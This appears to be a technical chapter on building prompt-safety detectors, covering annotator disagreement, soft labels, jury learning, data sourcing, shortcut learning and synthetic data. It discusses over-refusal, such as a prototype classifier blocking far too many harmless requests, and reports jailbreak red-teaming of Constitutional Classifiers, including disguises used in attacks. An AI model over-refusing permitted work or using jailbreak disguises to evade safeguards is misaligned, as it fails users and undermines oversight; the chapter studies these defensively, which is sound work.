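
### Model annotators or people?

The main advantage of model annotators is that they save human labour. The students who labelled AIMS took a median of 57 seconds per annotation. At that rate, one person would need about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, to label the 1.9 million items that *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started with. People can work faster if they don't have to write a sentence about the user's aim, but collecting three labels per item would cancel out much of the time saved.

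Models can label the same text differently, even though they don't get tired and a developer can give them all exactly the same instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, including pairs from the same family. The responses were all about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and the strongest annotator was GPT-4o, so newer models labelling prompts might disagree more or less often. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers requests that include images, also reports that three judge models often disagreed.

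Oesterling and colleagues expect human annotators to disagree even more, citing earlier studies of safety labels. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model may therefore get labels that are more uniform but no more accurate.

It is less clear how much accuracy the developer gives up. In the check on 100 descriptions of users' aims, a model agreed with a human expert 74% of the time (a kappa of 0.480), while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time. With only 100 items, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. People may be better at recognising disguised harmful prompts, which Ferrao and colleagues suggest is why their annotators moved so many adversarial prompts from safe to harmful.

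Mistakes by a model annotator can do more damage in training than the same number of mistakes by people. A tired person may mislabel one question about nuclear medicine, but other annotators will label similar questions correctly, and the detector learns mostly from those. A model that treats the word "nuclear" as a sign of danger will label many such questions as harmful, and the detector will learn to do the same. If that model also labelled the test prompts, the developer won't notice the problem. Adding more model annotators helps only where their mistakes differ.

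### Three causes of disagreement

Knowing how often annotators disagree doesn't tell a developer what to do about it. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes, which need different remedies.

Some annotators misunderstand the task or do it carelessly. For example, many datasets have only one label for each pair of prompt and response, and an annotator who should judge the response may flag the pair because the prompt is harmful. Clearer instructions, better training and regular checks can reduce these mistakes.

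In other cases the rule is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote an insult to discuss it. The prompt "Which household chemicals must not be mixed?" is also hard to label if the content policy doesn't mention safety information. More training won't help until the developer decides what the rule means, rewrites it, and relabels the prompts it affects.

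Annotators who understand a rule may also disagree because they have different values. One person may consider a joke about a religious group harmless, while another sees it as part of a pattern of abuse. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the detector should follow.

Ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate as causes of disagreement. Defining when a joke becomes hateful, for example, means choosing between the values of people who disagree about it. A developer who wants the detector to follow a written content policy can make that choice and put it in the rules. Any remaining disagreement is then an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rules. If the developer wants the detector to match its users' judgements, the disagreement is part of what it has to learn.

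### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

To find the cause of a disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues fit a small model to each annotator's labels. They call it an *annotator policy model*, where "policy" means the rules the annotator seems to follow, not the developer's content policy. The more obvious method, asking annotators for their reasons, adds a lot of work, and both people and models often give reasons that didn't determine their answers.

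GPT-4o first listed words and phrases in BeaverTails that were relevant to safety. Similar entries, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder", were then merged into broader concepts, which left 483 concepts. A model that measures similarity of meaning marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as "mentions a weapon". "Mentions a weapon in a harmful way" is excluded because annotators might disagree about it.

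The last step is to predict the annotator's labels from the concepts. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w_j c_j)))

Here c_j is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the weight of that concept, and b is a starting value. Because b is negative, a text with no risky concepts counts as safe. Suppose b is −3, a mention of a weapon has a weight of 2, and step-by-step instructions have a weight of 2.5. A text that only mentions a weapon gets a probability of 0.27, and one that also contains instructions gets 0.82. Another annotator's weights might show that weapons make no difference to their labels.

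The other version consists of rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and contains instructions". A text is unsafe if any rule applies. The researchers can compare two annotators by looking for rules that appear in only one annotator's list.

In a test of the method, GPT-4o produced two sets of labels, with instructions to treat weapons as safe in the first and drugs as safe in the second. Only the model fitted to the first set used certain concepts about drugs, and only the model fitted to the second used certain concepts about weapons, so the method had recovered the instructions from the labels alone.

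The fitted models are still rough summaries, reproducing between 71% and 83% of the labels from the five model annotators. On responses from WildGuardMix, the rules caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that an annotator had flagged as harmful.

### Human disagreement in the DICES ratings

The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) created this dataset to study how judgements of safety vary. Most labelling projects use three to five people per item, but in the part of DICES used here, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A safety expert also labelled every conversation. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply, so the results don't show how often people disagree about prompts.

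Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert's labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and flagged conversations because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was safe. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert considered such replies safe, but the researchers treat both cases as ambiguity in the instructions, which didn't clearly cover them.

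Carelessness may explain some of the apparent misunderstandings. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label, but Oesterling and colleagues report using the ratings of all 123.

To look for differences in values, they also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education flagged the reply as unsafe medical advice, but those with a high-school education or less did not. These are individual conversations, and the researchers don't claim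 that age or education caused the differences.

Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group flagged but the overall majority passed. A detector trained on majority labels wouldn't learn that these groups considered those conversations harmful. The researchers suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. This would catch more of what those groups consider harmful. But every rule in this method is a reason to flag something, so adding rules could only make the combined set stricter and wouldn't help a group that thinks the majority flags too much.

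### Turning several answers into one label

The choice of annotators can change a label even if every annotator is careful and no one changes their mind. Suppose 10% of group A and 80% of group B would flag a prompt as harmful. If 60% of the annotators come from group A and 40% from group B, the share who would flag it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%, so the majority label is safe. If 40% come from group A and 60% from group B, the share is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52%, so the label is harmful.

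With only three annotators per prompt, the label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 38% of all annotators would flag a prompt, there is a 32% chance that at least two of three chosen at random will flag it. The chance rises to 53% if 52% of all annotators would flag it.

The table shows how four methods would treat the same prompt if the developer could ask everyone in the pool. The limits of the borderline class and the make-up of the jury are invented.

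| Method | 60% of annotators from group A | 40% of annotators from group A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Harmful |
| Borderline class, if 30% to 70% flag the prompt | Borderline | Borderline |
| Soft label | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Jury, with half the seats for each group | Safe (45% flag it) | Safe (45% flag it) |

Majority vote works well against occasional slips, because two careful annotators outvote one careless one. When annotators disagree because their values differ, it also discards the smaller group's view, as if that view were a slip. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier of toxic comments that scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.73 once the test also took account of annotators outside the majority.

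### Borderline classes and soft labels

A borderline class at least records that a prompt is in dispute. The Qwen Team found such prompts by comparing a strict detector with a permissive one, while Liu, Miao and colleagues at Ant Group ran a single model, GLM-5.1, several times. The model first labelled every item, and the team kept those whose new label matched the original. The model then labelled the remaining items three more times. When all three runs agreed on a new label, an expert checked it, and the team either kept the correction or removed the item. When the runs split two to one, the team labelled the item "borderline".

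The final dataset contains 44,763 borderline items, or 5.5% of the total. The team aimed for about 5% when it balanced the dataset, so this share doesn't measure how often labels are in dispute. As with the Qwen Team's procedure, the borderline label reflects a model's uncertainty, which may not match disagreement among people.

*SafeAtlas-VL* describes a finer, five-level scale based on three different models. An item gets an outer level, safe or unsafe, only if all three models agree. The three levels in between record different patterns of disagreement. Using several models makes the labels less dependent on any one model, but they still don't show what people think.

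A *soft label* records the share of annotators who flagged the prompt, such as 0.38, where a hard label would record only "safe". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes two ways to obtain one, counting votes and asking each annotator how likely the prompt is to be harmful. Vote counts are coarse when there are few annotators. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm, three people labelled each item, so a soft label can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1.

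During training, the usual loss for one prompt is

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is the label and p is the detector's score. The loss is lowest when p equals s. If the detector currently gives the prompt a score of 0.30, a hard label of 0 ("safe") will push the score down, while a soft label of 0.38 will push it up slightly. The operator still has to choose a threshold, but a score near 0.4 now suggests that a substantial minority would object to the prompt.

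It is uncertain whether soft labels improve the detector's decisions, because the available experiments cover related tasks and their results conflict. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments with unstated parts, which annotators often disagree about. Soft labels raised recall on the implicit cases from 0.608 to 0.706, but the training objective changed along with the labels, so the information about disagreement may not account for the whole gain.

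*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds no significant gain from using soft labels instead of majority labels on social-media posts that annotators disagreed about. For posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, the model with soft labels scored 0.605 and the one with majority labels 0.595, a difference that could easily be chance. About 70% of the soft-label model's predictions on disputed posts matched the majority. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels had little effect on overall agreement and mainly changed which annotators' judgements the model matched and on which comments. The model's scores were only slightly better than a simple word-based baseline at separating disputed comments from undisputed ones.

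Given these results, a developer has little reason to expect a large improvement from soft labels alone. Keeping the individual votes is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no extra effort once people have cast them, and the developer can later combine them in another way.

### Choosing a jury

A soft label of 0.38 doesn't show which annotators make up the 38%. They might be spread evenly across groups of annotators, or they might include nearly everyone from the group the prompt insults. Gordon and colleagues developed *jury learning* so that developers can take this into account.

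The method trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a new text. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury of annotators, for example six seats for women and six for men, or more seats for people who often face online abuse. For each text, the system picks annotators who fit those seats, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with other annotators who fit the same seats, so that the result doesn't depend on one jury.

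In the worked example, a jury with equal seats for both groups gives 45% and the label "safe", whichever pool the labels came from. Equal seats are also a choice, and giving group B two thirds of the seats would raise the share to 57% and change the label to "harmful". The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group, but can make that decision openly and change it without collecting new labels.

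Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's annotators would have supplied. This change in makeup altered the verdict on 14% of comments. Their model also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

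The study shows that the jury's make-up affects verdicts in practice, but it does not show that the 14% of verdicts that changed were better. Whether they were better depends on whose judgement the community wanted. The method is also poorly suited to questions that need expertise, such as whether a request about a virus would help someone build a weapon. For those questions, a developer has more reason to rely on specialists and a detailed rule.

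Jury learning also depends on predicting each annotator's labels well, which is difficult when each person has labelled only a few examples. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested a simpler method that models each annotator and averages the predictions with equal weight. This method did worse on disputed posts than training on majority labels or soft labels. The paper names jury learning as a stronger alternative but does not test it.

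A developer can use the method only if they know who gave each label and have recruited enough people from the groups that matter. Among the 18 annotators listed for Granite Guardian, one is Native American and none is Asian. A jury seat for a Native American annotator would depend on one person's labels, and the developer could not fill a seat for an Asian annotator.

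## Choosing which prompts go into the training set

A detector can't learn about a kind of prompt that its training set doesn't contain, even if every label is correct. The choice of prompts also matters because the detector learns any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including features unrelated to harm.

### Four sources of prompts

Real traffic most closely resembles the prompts the detector will classify in use. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did not perform well on OpenAI's own traffic. Texts in the traffic were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate, while the public datasets mostly held short texts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. But very little traffic is harmful. In one sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those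 rates, a developer who labelled 100,000 random prompts would find about 40 involving self-harm and 17 containing hateful threats. Traffic also reflects the current users of one product, and a service that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample.

Testers can write the harmful prompts that traffic lacks. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) started from examples testers wrote for each risk category, with particular attention to borderline cases. Such prompts over-represent deliberate misuse and whatever the testers happened to think of. They include few of the routine requests that make up most traffic, so a detector trained on them alone would probably block too many harmless requests.

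Public datasets are cheap and already labelled, but the labels follow someone else's rules. Their harmful prompts can also be too obvious. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in the public collections AdvBench and JailbreakBench. A detector trained only on requests like these would mostly catch what the main model already refuses. Combining many datasets doesn't guarantee coverage either. Liu and colleagues drew DT-Guard's data from six areas of safety research, including jailbreaks, but only 10,972 (1.35%) of the 811,897 items left after cleaning and balancing were prompts that use an attack technique.

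A developer can use a language model to generate prompts for any category, but the results depend on the instructions and the model's tendencies, and many models refuse to write harmful text at all. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues at Capital One (2025) found the safety-trained Llama 3 less effective at producing malicious prompts and used another model, Mixtral, to rewrite them.

| Source | What it over-represents | What a detector trained on it alone would probably get wrong |
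|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | Routine requests from current users | Misses rare harms and kinds of misuse that users haven't tried yet |
| Prompts written by testers | Deliberate attacks on subjects the testers thought of | Flags unusual but harmless requests |
| Public datasets | Short, explicit texts | Misses long or indirect requests and harms specific to one product |
| Generated prompts | The listed categories, in the generator's style | Misses unlisted subjects and the ways real users phrase things |

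### When a word becomes the rule

Suppose a training set contains 9,500 prompts without the word "kill", of which 40% are harmful, and 200 prompts with it, all harmful. Flagging every prompt that contains "kill" is always correct on this set. Using the rest of the prompt wouldn't improve accuracy on those 200, so the detector may never learn to do so. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training set but isn't the reason for the label. A detector that learned this shortcut would also flag a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process.

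OpenAI found that its moderation classifier had learned several shortcuts. One version flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Another version gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets of tweets, so the symbol indicated a text's source and the source was a good predictor of its label.

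An experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that such cues are common in public data. They trained a classifier using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. It scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on new prompts from the same collections, measured by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The score fell to 0.75 on 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones sounded respectable and harmless ones sounded alarming. A detector can therefore do very well on held-out prompts from its own sources while relying on little more than vocabulary.

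Generated data can introduce shortcuts of its own. Ilin and colleagues produced a million extra prompts, using language models with safety training for the harmless ones and models without it for the harmful ones. If the two kinds of model differ in sentence length or tone, a detector could learn to identify which kind generated a prompt instead of whether the prompt is harmful. The team doesn't report testing for this.

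*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a test for shortcuts in training data, used for a system that sorts legal notices in Portuguese and learns mostly from generated text. Before training the system, the developers fit a simple classifier using only surface features, such as a text's length or the presence of a phrase. If that classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the data contain a shortcut. The developers also plant a known shortcut to confirm that the test detects it.

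After training, Markov and colleagues looked for shortcuts the classifier had learned. A program removed words from a flagged text one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, leaving the part that the classifier depended on. Texts averaging 722 characters shrank to about 16. The team estimated that 97% of these remnants were unsafe. The other 3% included stray punctuation and long fragments that the model seemed to have memorised.

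### Hard negatives and minimally changed pairs

To break the link between "kill" and harm, the developer can add harmless prompts that contain the word. A harmless prompt that looks like a harmful one is called a *hard negative*. In the example above, adding 50 hard negatives would lower the harmful share of prompts with "kill" from 100% to 80%. The word would still be strong evidence of harm, because only 40% of the other prompts are harmful. Adding 300 would lower the share to 40%, and the word alone would then carry no information about the label. A handful of counterexamples is usually too few, as in the "all immigrants" example, where 4 of the 21 texts containing the phrase were safe.

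Even 300 harmless prompts containing "kill" may not be enough if they are too similar. If all of them are about computers, the detector can learn that "kill" is harmful unless "process" or "server" appears nearby, and it will still flag a question about killing weeds.

*Minimally changed pairs*, also called contrast pairs, make the detector less likely to treat a word like "hate" as a sign of harm by itself. Each pair consists of a harmful prompt and a harmless one that differ as little as possible. One of OpenAI's examples is "I hate black people!" and "I hate black cats!" Both prompts contain "I", "hate" and "black", so only the object of the hatred helps to predict the label.

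Markov and colleagues produced such contrasts in bulk after an early version of their classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The average score for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 once they added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training set. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about the share of harmful prompts in the test.) The templates reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay". Pairs that change only the subject can't fully fix this because the group names always appear in the hateful sentence,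 so the training set also needs harmless sentences about the same groups.

Good hard negatives are difficult to write. For their reworded test set, Mishra and colleagues had one language model replace one or two words of a harmless instruction with violent-sounding ones, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." A second model checked that the task was unchanged and still harmless. Without a limit on the number of changed words, the first model filled the requests with violent language or changed the task. The team read ten of the final pairs and found about two of them weak.

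Training on one kind of hard negative may also leave the detector prone to false alarms on another. Mishra and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. More than three quarters of the harmless ones came from collections of innocent requests that models tend to refuse. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged about 4% of the alarming-sounding harmless prompts, matching the language model's own refusal rate. At that threshold, the classifier caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the language model refused, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the language model refused only 4% of those. Most of the false alarms now came from elaborate phrasing instead of violent words. A classifier that read the prompt's text instead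 of the activations gained only about three points from the same training examples, so the benefit of hard negatives also depends on the model that learns from them.

### Selecting the prompts a detector is unsure about

People can label only a small fraction of real traffic, and random selection would spend most of their time on obviously harmless prompts. *Active learning* uses the current detector to choose which prompts they label next. In its simplest form, called uncertainty selection, it works as follows:

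1. Train a first detector on whatever labelled prompts are available.
2. Run it on a large pool of unlabelled prompts.
3. Select the prompts with scores closest to 0.5.
4. Have people label them, add them to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat with the new detector.

Prompts near the middle teach the detector most because neither label would confirm what it already predicts. With the usual loss, a label pushes the detector's output by an amount proportional to the gap between the label (0 or 1) and the score p. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average size of that push is

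p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 for a prompt scored 0.5 but only 0.04 for one scored 0.98, whose label will nearly always be as expected.

The formula also treats the detector's confident mistakes as uninformative. If the detector gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.02, nobody labels it, and the detector keeps missing that kind of prompt. OpenAI's procedure from 2022 therefore combined three ways of selecting prompts. The first took prompts at random, which gave confident mistakes some chance of being included. The second took prompts that scored above a threshold in some category, to collect likely examples of rare harms, and the third took the most uncertain prompts. The team then weighted the selected prompts by the square root of the size of the group they came from, so a group with 10,000 prompts would count ten times as much as a group with 100, instead of a hundred times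 as much.

Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of active learning by comparing it with random selection. They started both runs with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, chose about 2,000, labelled them and retrained the classifier. The last two columns show how many undesired texts each method would find among 2,000.

| Category | Share, random | Share, active | Number in 2,000, random | Number in 2,000, active |
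|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 | 13 |
| Any undesired content | 3.43% | 40.46% | 69 | 809 |

After three rounds, the actively trained classifier was better in every category, by a factor of up to ten for rare ones. A classifier can hardly learn to recognize self-harm from two examples per round, but it can make progress with 37.

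Ferrao and colleagues used uncertainty only once, to choose prompts for AIMS. They selected prompts with scores from 0.35 to 0.65, and by the formula above, even a prompt at either end of that range has 91% of the maximum expected effect. Of the selected prompts, 70.1% were adversarial, so prompts that disguise the user's aim seem to be especially hard for small classifiers. Different prompts may be hard for a larger detector.

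Uncertainty can also mean that a prompt is nonsense or that annotators will never agree on it. Ilin and colleagues allowed for a related problem when they selected difficult examples from labelled data. They ranked the examples by the classifier's loss, discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, and selected the remaining examples that were harder than average. The 20% cutoff was a rule of thumb and will also have removed some valid but very hard prompts.

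Selecting prompts this way produces a training set that no longer resembles real traffic. Undesired content makes up 3.4% of OpenAI's random sample and 40% of its actively selected one. Deliberately balanced datasets are similar; 39% of the items in DT-Guard's are unsafe. A detector trained on such a set tends to overestimate how likely harm is in ordinary use, so the developer has to correct for this when setting the threshold. The set also can't be used to estimate how often users make harmful requests. The developer needs a separate random sample for both purposes.

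### Generating prompts on both sides of the line

Selection can only find prompts that are already in the pool. A company that wants to block help with biological weapons will have few real examples, and it can't wait for more. Anthropic instead generated training data from written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules list both the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a detector for prompts and a second classifier that checks the main model's answer as it is being produced.

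A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests writes prompts covering every category in the constitution. The same model then writes harmful and harmless answers to each prompt, and another model removes any refusals. Next, the developers expand the set with altered versions of these texts. According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers Block 95% of AI Jailbreak Attempts*, the alterations include translations and the kinds of disguise used in jailbreaks. Anthropic fine-tunes its classifiers on the expanded set.

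The harmless prompts in the training set need as much planning as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual detector built in a similar way. Each of its rules specifies both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support, legal discussion and defensive analysis. The developers then generate harmless prompts that share a topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones but differ in intent. They also split each broad area into narrow subcategories so that rare risks get their own examples.

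*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work, shows how much the balance can matter. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by testers but refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version was about as robust on generated tests and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. NeuronFeed reports that this increase was measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. If the figure is in percentage points, it corresponds to 19 conversations. The updated classifiers also required 23.7% more computation, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

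Learn Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of the research, reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The prompt detector's own recall may be lower, because the second classifier could still stop an attack that the detector missed. The test prompts were generated, like the training data, and attacks by determined people may look different.

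Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), which reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The successor uses 40 times less computation than the team's baseline, a classifier that judges the prompt and the answer together. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The 0.05% is a total rate on real traffic, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was an increase measured on a sample. The successor also has a different design, with small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, so better training data can't explain all of the improvement.

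### Checking what the generator wrote

A generated prompt usually gets its label from the instruction that produced it. If the developer asked for a harmful prompt, the result is labelled "harmful", even when the generator failed to produce one. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set, and adding them without further checks made the classifier worse. Generated data helped when they used it more carefully. To start training the classifier to detect self-harm, for instance, they used templates that specified a random narrator, situation and writing level. The templates also banned the phrase "self-harm" from the text so that the classifier couldn't rely on it.

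Rad and colleagues built the checks into the generation process. They began with 600 examples from each of four categories of harm. In the first stage, a fine-tuned Llama model received a category and a numerical summary of an existing prompt, and wrote a new prompt close to the original in meaning. In the second stage, another model rewrote these prompts. Each rewrite had to differ enough from its original, belong to the same category and make at least one of the requested changes. If it failed, an evaluating model explained why and the rewriting model tried again.

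The table gives the average F1 over the four categories, in percent, for two small classifiers. The last column shows the results when the team used the same number of rewrites without checking them.

| Classifier and dataset | Original examples | With first stage | With checked rewrites | With unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 57 | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 68 | 73 | 77 | 76 |
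| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 63 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 65 | 73 | 77 | 73 |

Checking the rewrites helped in all four cases. On BeaverTails, ModernBERT did worse with unchecked rewrites than with none. The gains over the original examples are large, but the team started with only 600 examples per category and didn't test whether more real prompts would have helped as much. The published results also cover only the four categories of harm and don't show whether the added data made the classifiers flag more harmless prompts.

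Ilin and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning to make the generator find weaknesses in the classifier, with a higher reward the worse the classifier did on the generator's prompts. The classifier then trained on 10,000 of these prompts. But a classifier does badly both on difficult prompts and on prompts with the wrong label, so the generator soon produced unsafe prompts when it was supposed to write safe ones, and the reverse. Some of the "safe" prompts that the paper prints as failures are closer to good hard negatives, such as a request for a history project on the causes of mass shootings in the United States. The training process needs a separate check on the labels to distinguish such prompts from mislabelled ones.

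The results on ToxicChat reflect this. Before training on any of these prompts, the classifier had an F1 of 68.6%. It fell to 57.2% with prompts from a generator that the team had only fine-tuned on hard examples, to 56.6% with the reinforcement-learning generator, and to 47.0% after a second round of reinforcement learning. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.737 to 0.783 with the fine-tuned generator and to 0.776 with the first round of reinforcement learning, so the classifier ranked prompts better even though its fixed threshold no longer suited its scores. The second round lowered this measure as well, to 0.694. Reinforcement learning did not improve on plain fine-tuning of the generator on either measure.

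### What happens when the mix changes

Markov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of data sources. They trained the same classifier on three datasets, each adding data to the previous one, and tested each version on OpenAI's traffic. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled examples from traffic |
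|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Traffic was the smallest of the three additions but made by far the largest difference, especially for self-harm. The team added it last, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked alone. The synthetic examples helped with hate, for which the team had designed contrasting templates, but the score for graphic violence fell.

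Unlabelled traffic also helped when the only labels came from public data. In another version, the team used 100,000 unlabelled texts to discourage the classifier from representing public data and traffic differently, which raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. This added almost nothing once the training set included the 60,000 labelled examples.

Adding more generated prompts has a less predictable effect. Ilin and colleagues added between 100,000 and a million of them to the training data of a small, 300-million-parameter classifier. The table shows F1 in percent.

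| Generated prompts added | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 49.2 | 82.9 |
| 100,000 | 62.7 | 58.9 | 77.6 |
| 200,000 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 81.3 |
| 500,000 | 66.1 | 56.0 | 79.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 64.7 | 55.4 | 85.5 |

On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 generated prompts gave the whole benefit, and adding more reduced it. On WildGuard, the classifier needed the full million to do better than it did without any. Filtering the prompts improved results on ToxicChat more than adding prompts did. When the team kept only generated prompts that resembled real ToxicChat prompts with the same label, F1 rose from 55% to 77%. Part of this gain may come from removing mislabelled prompts, since a harmful prompt labelled "safe" would rarely resemble the real safe ones. The filter also discards generated prompts about subjects that the real examples don't cover, a drawback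 that testing on ToxicChat can't detect.

A detector's overall score can hide a change in the kind of errors it makes. Mishra and colleagues compared four versions of a small training set for Latent Guard, a detector that needs no fine-tuning. Latent Guard compares a main model's internal activations on a new prompt with the averages for about 100 harmful and 100 harmless training prompts. The first version drew on a wide range of sources and included harmless requests that sound harmful. The second used harmful requests the main model had refused and harmless ones it had answered. The third added more harmful prompts to the second, including some the main model had answered. The fourth used 100 harmful prompts drawn at random from that larger pool.

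| Training set | AUROC | Disguised harmful prompts missed | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of sources | 0.628 | 39% | 43% |
| Refused and answered requests | 0.625 | 38% | 45% |
| Further harmful prompts added | 0.624 | 22% | 67% |
| Random draw from the larger pool | 0.626 | 26% | 65% |

The four training sets give practically the same AUROC, but the resulting detectors would behave very differently in use. Adding harmful prompts to the second set cut misses from 38% to 22% and raised false alarms from 45% to 67%. The detector became stricter without getting better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones. Latent Guard was weak on these prompts with every training set, and a fine-tuned detector might respond differently. Still, the result matches the Qwen Team's observation that the ratio of safe to unsafe examples affects how strict a detector is.

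### Languages and topics left out

Ilin and colleagues' final classifier scored 61.5% on OpenAI's moderation set, while the best earlier result they cite is 81.4%. They suspect the set covers kinds of unsafe content that their training datasets lacked. A million generated prompts didn't close the gap, perhaps because those prompts were based on the same datasets and shared their omissions.

Some topics are missing from every public dataset because they matter to only one company. Rad and colleagues mention attempts to extract a company's confidential information, which may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the product. They suggest that the company's safety team write a small set of examples by hand and then expand it with generated ones. The generated examples will vary the wording, but the team still has to think of each kind of attack.

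Gaps in language coverage are often larger. Only about 5% of OpenAI's training examples in 2022 were not in English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. AIMS contains only English prompts. In a set of 200,000 prompts, 5% would be 10,000, or 500 for each of 20 languages. If 2% of those concern self-harm, the detector has ten examples per language of how people write about it.

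Translating English prompts, as Anthropic reportedly did, is a cheap way to add examples in other languages, and the labels usually still apply. But translated prompts describe the harms English speakers wrote about. They won't contain a slur that exists only in Indonesian, or an innocent Indonesian idiom that sounds like a threat. A developer who needs such examples has to collect them from people who speak the language.

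## Fine-tuning the detector on labelled examples

The developer can fine-tune either a model that only classifies text or a general language model that writes the label as its answer.

### One training step in the two designs

The first design uses an *encoder*, a model that converts a text into numbers representing its meaning. A small extra network, the *classification head*, turns those numbers into one raw value per label. The softmax function, which also produces Shieldstral's score, then converts these values into probabilities.

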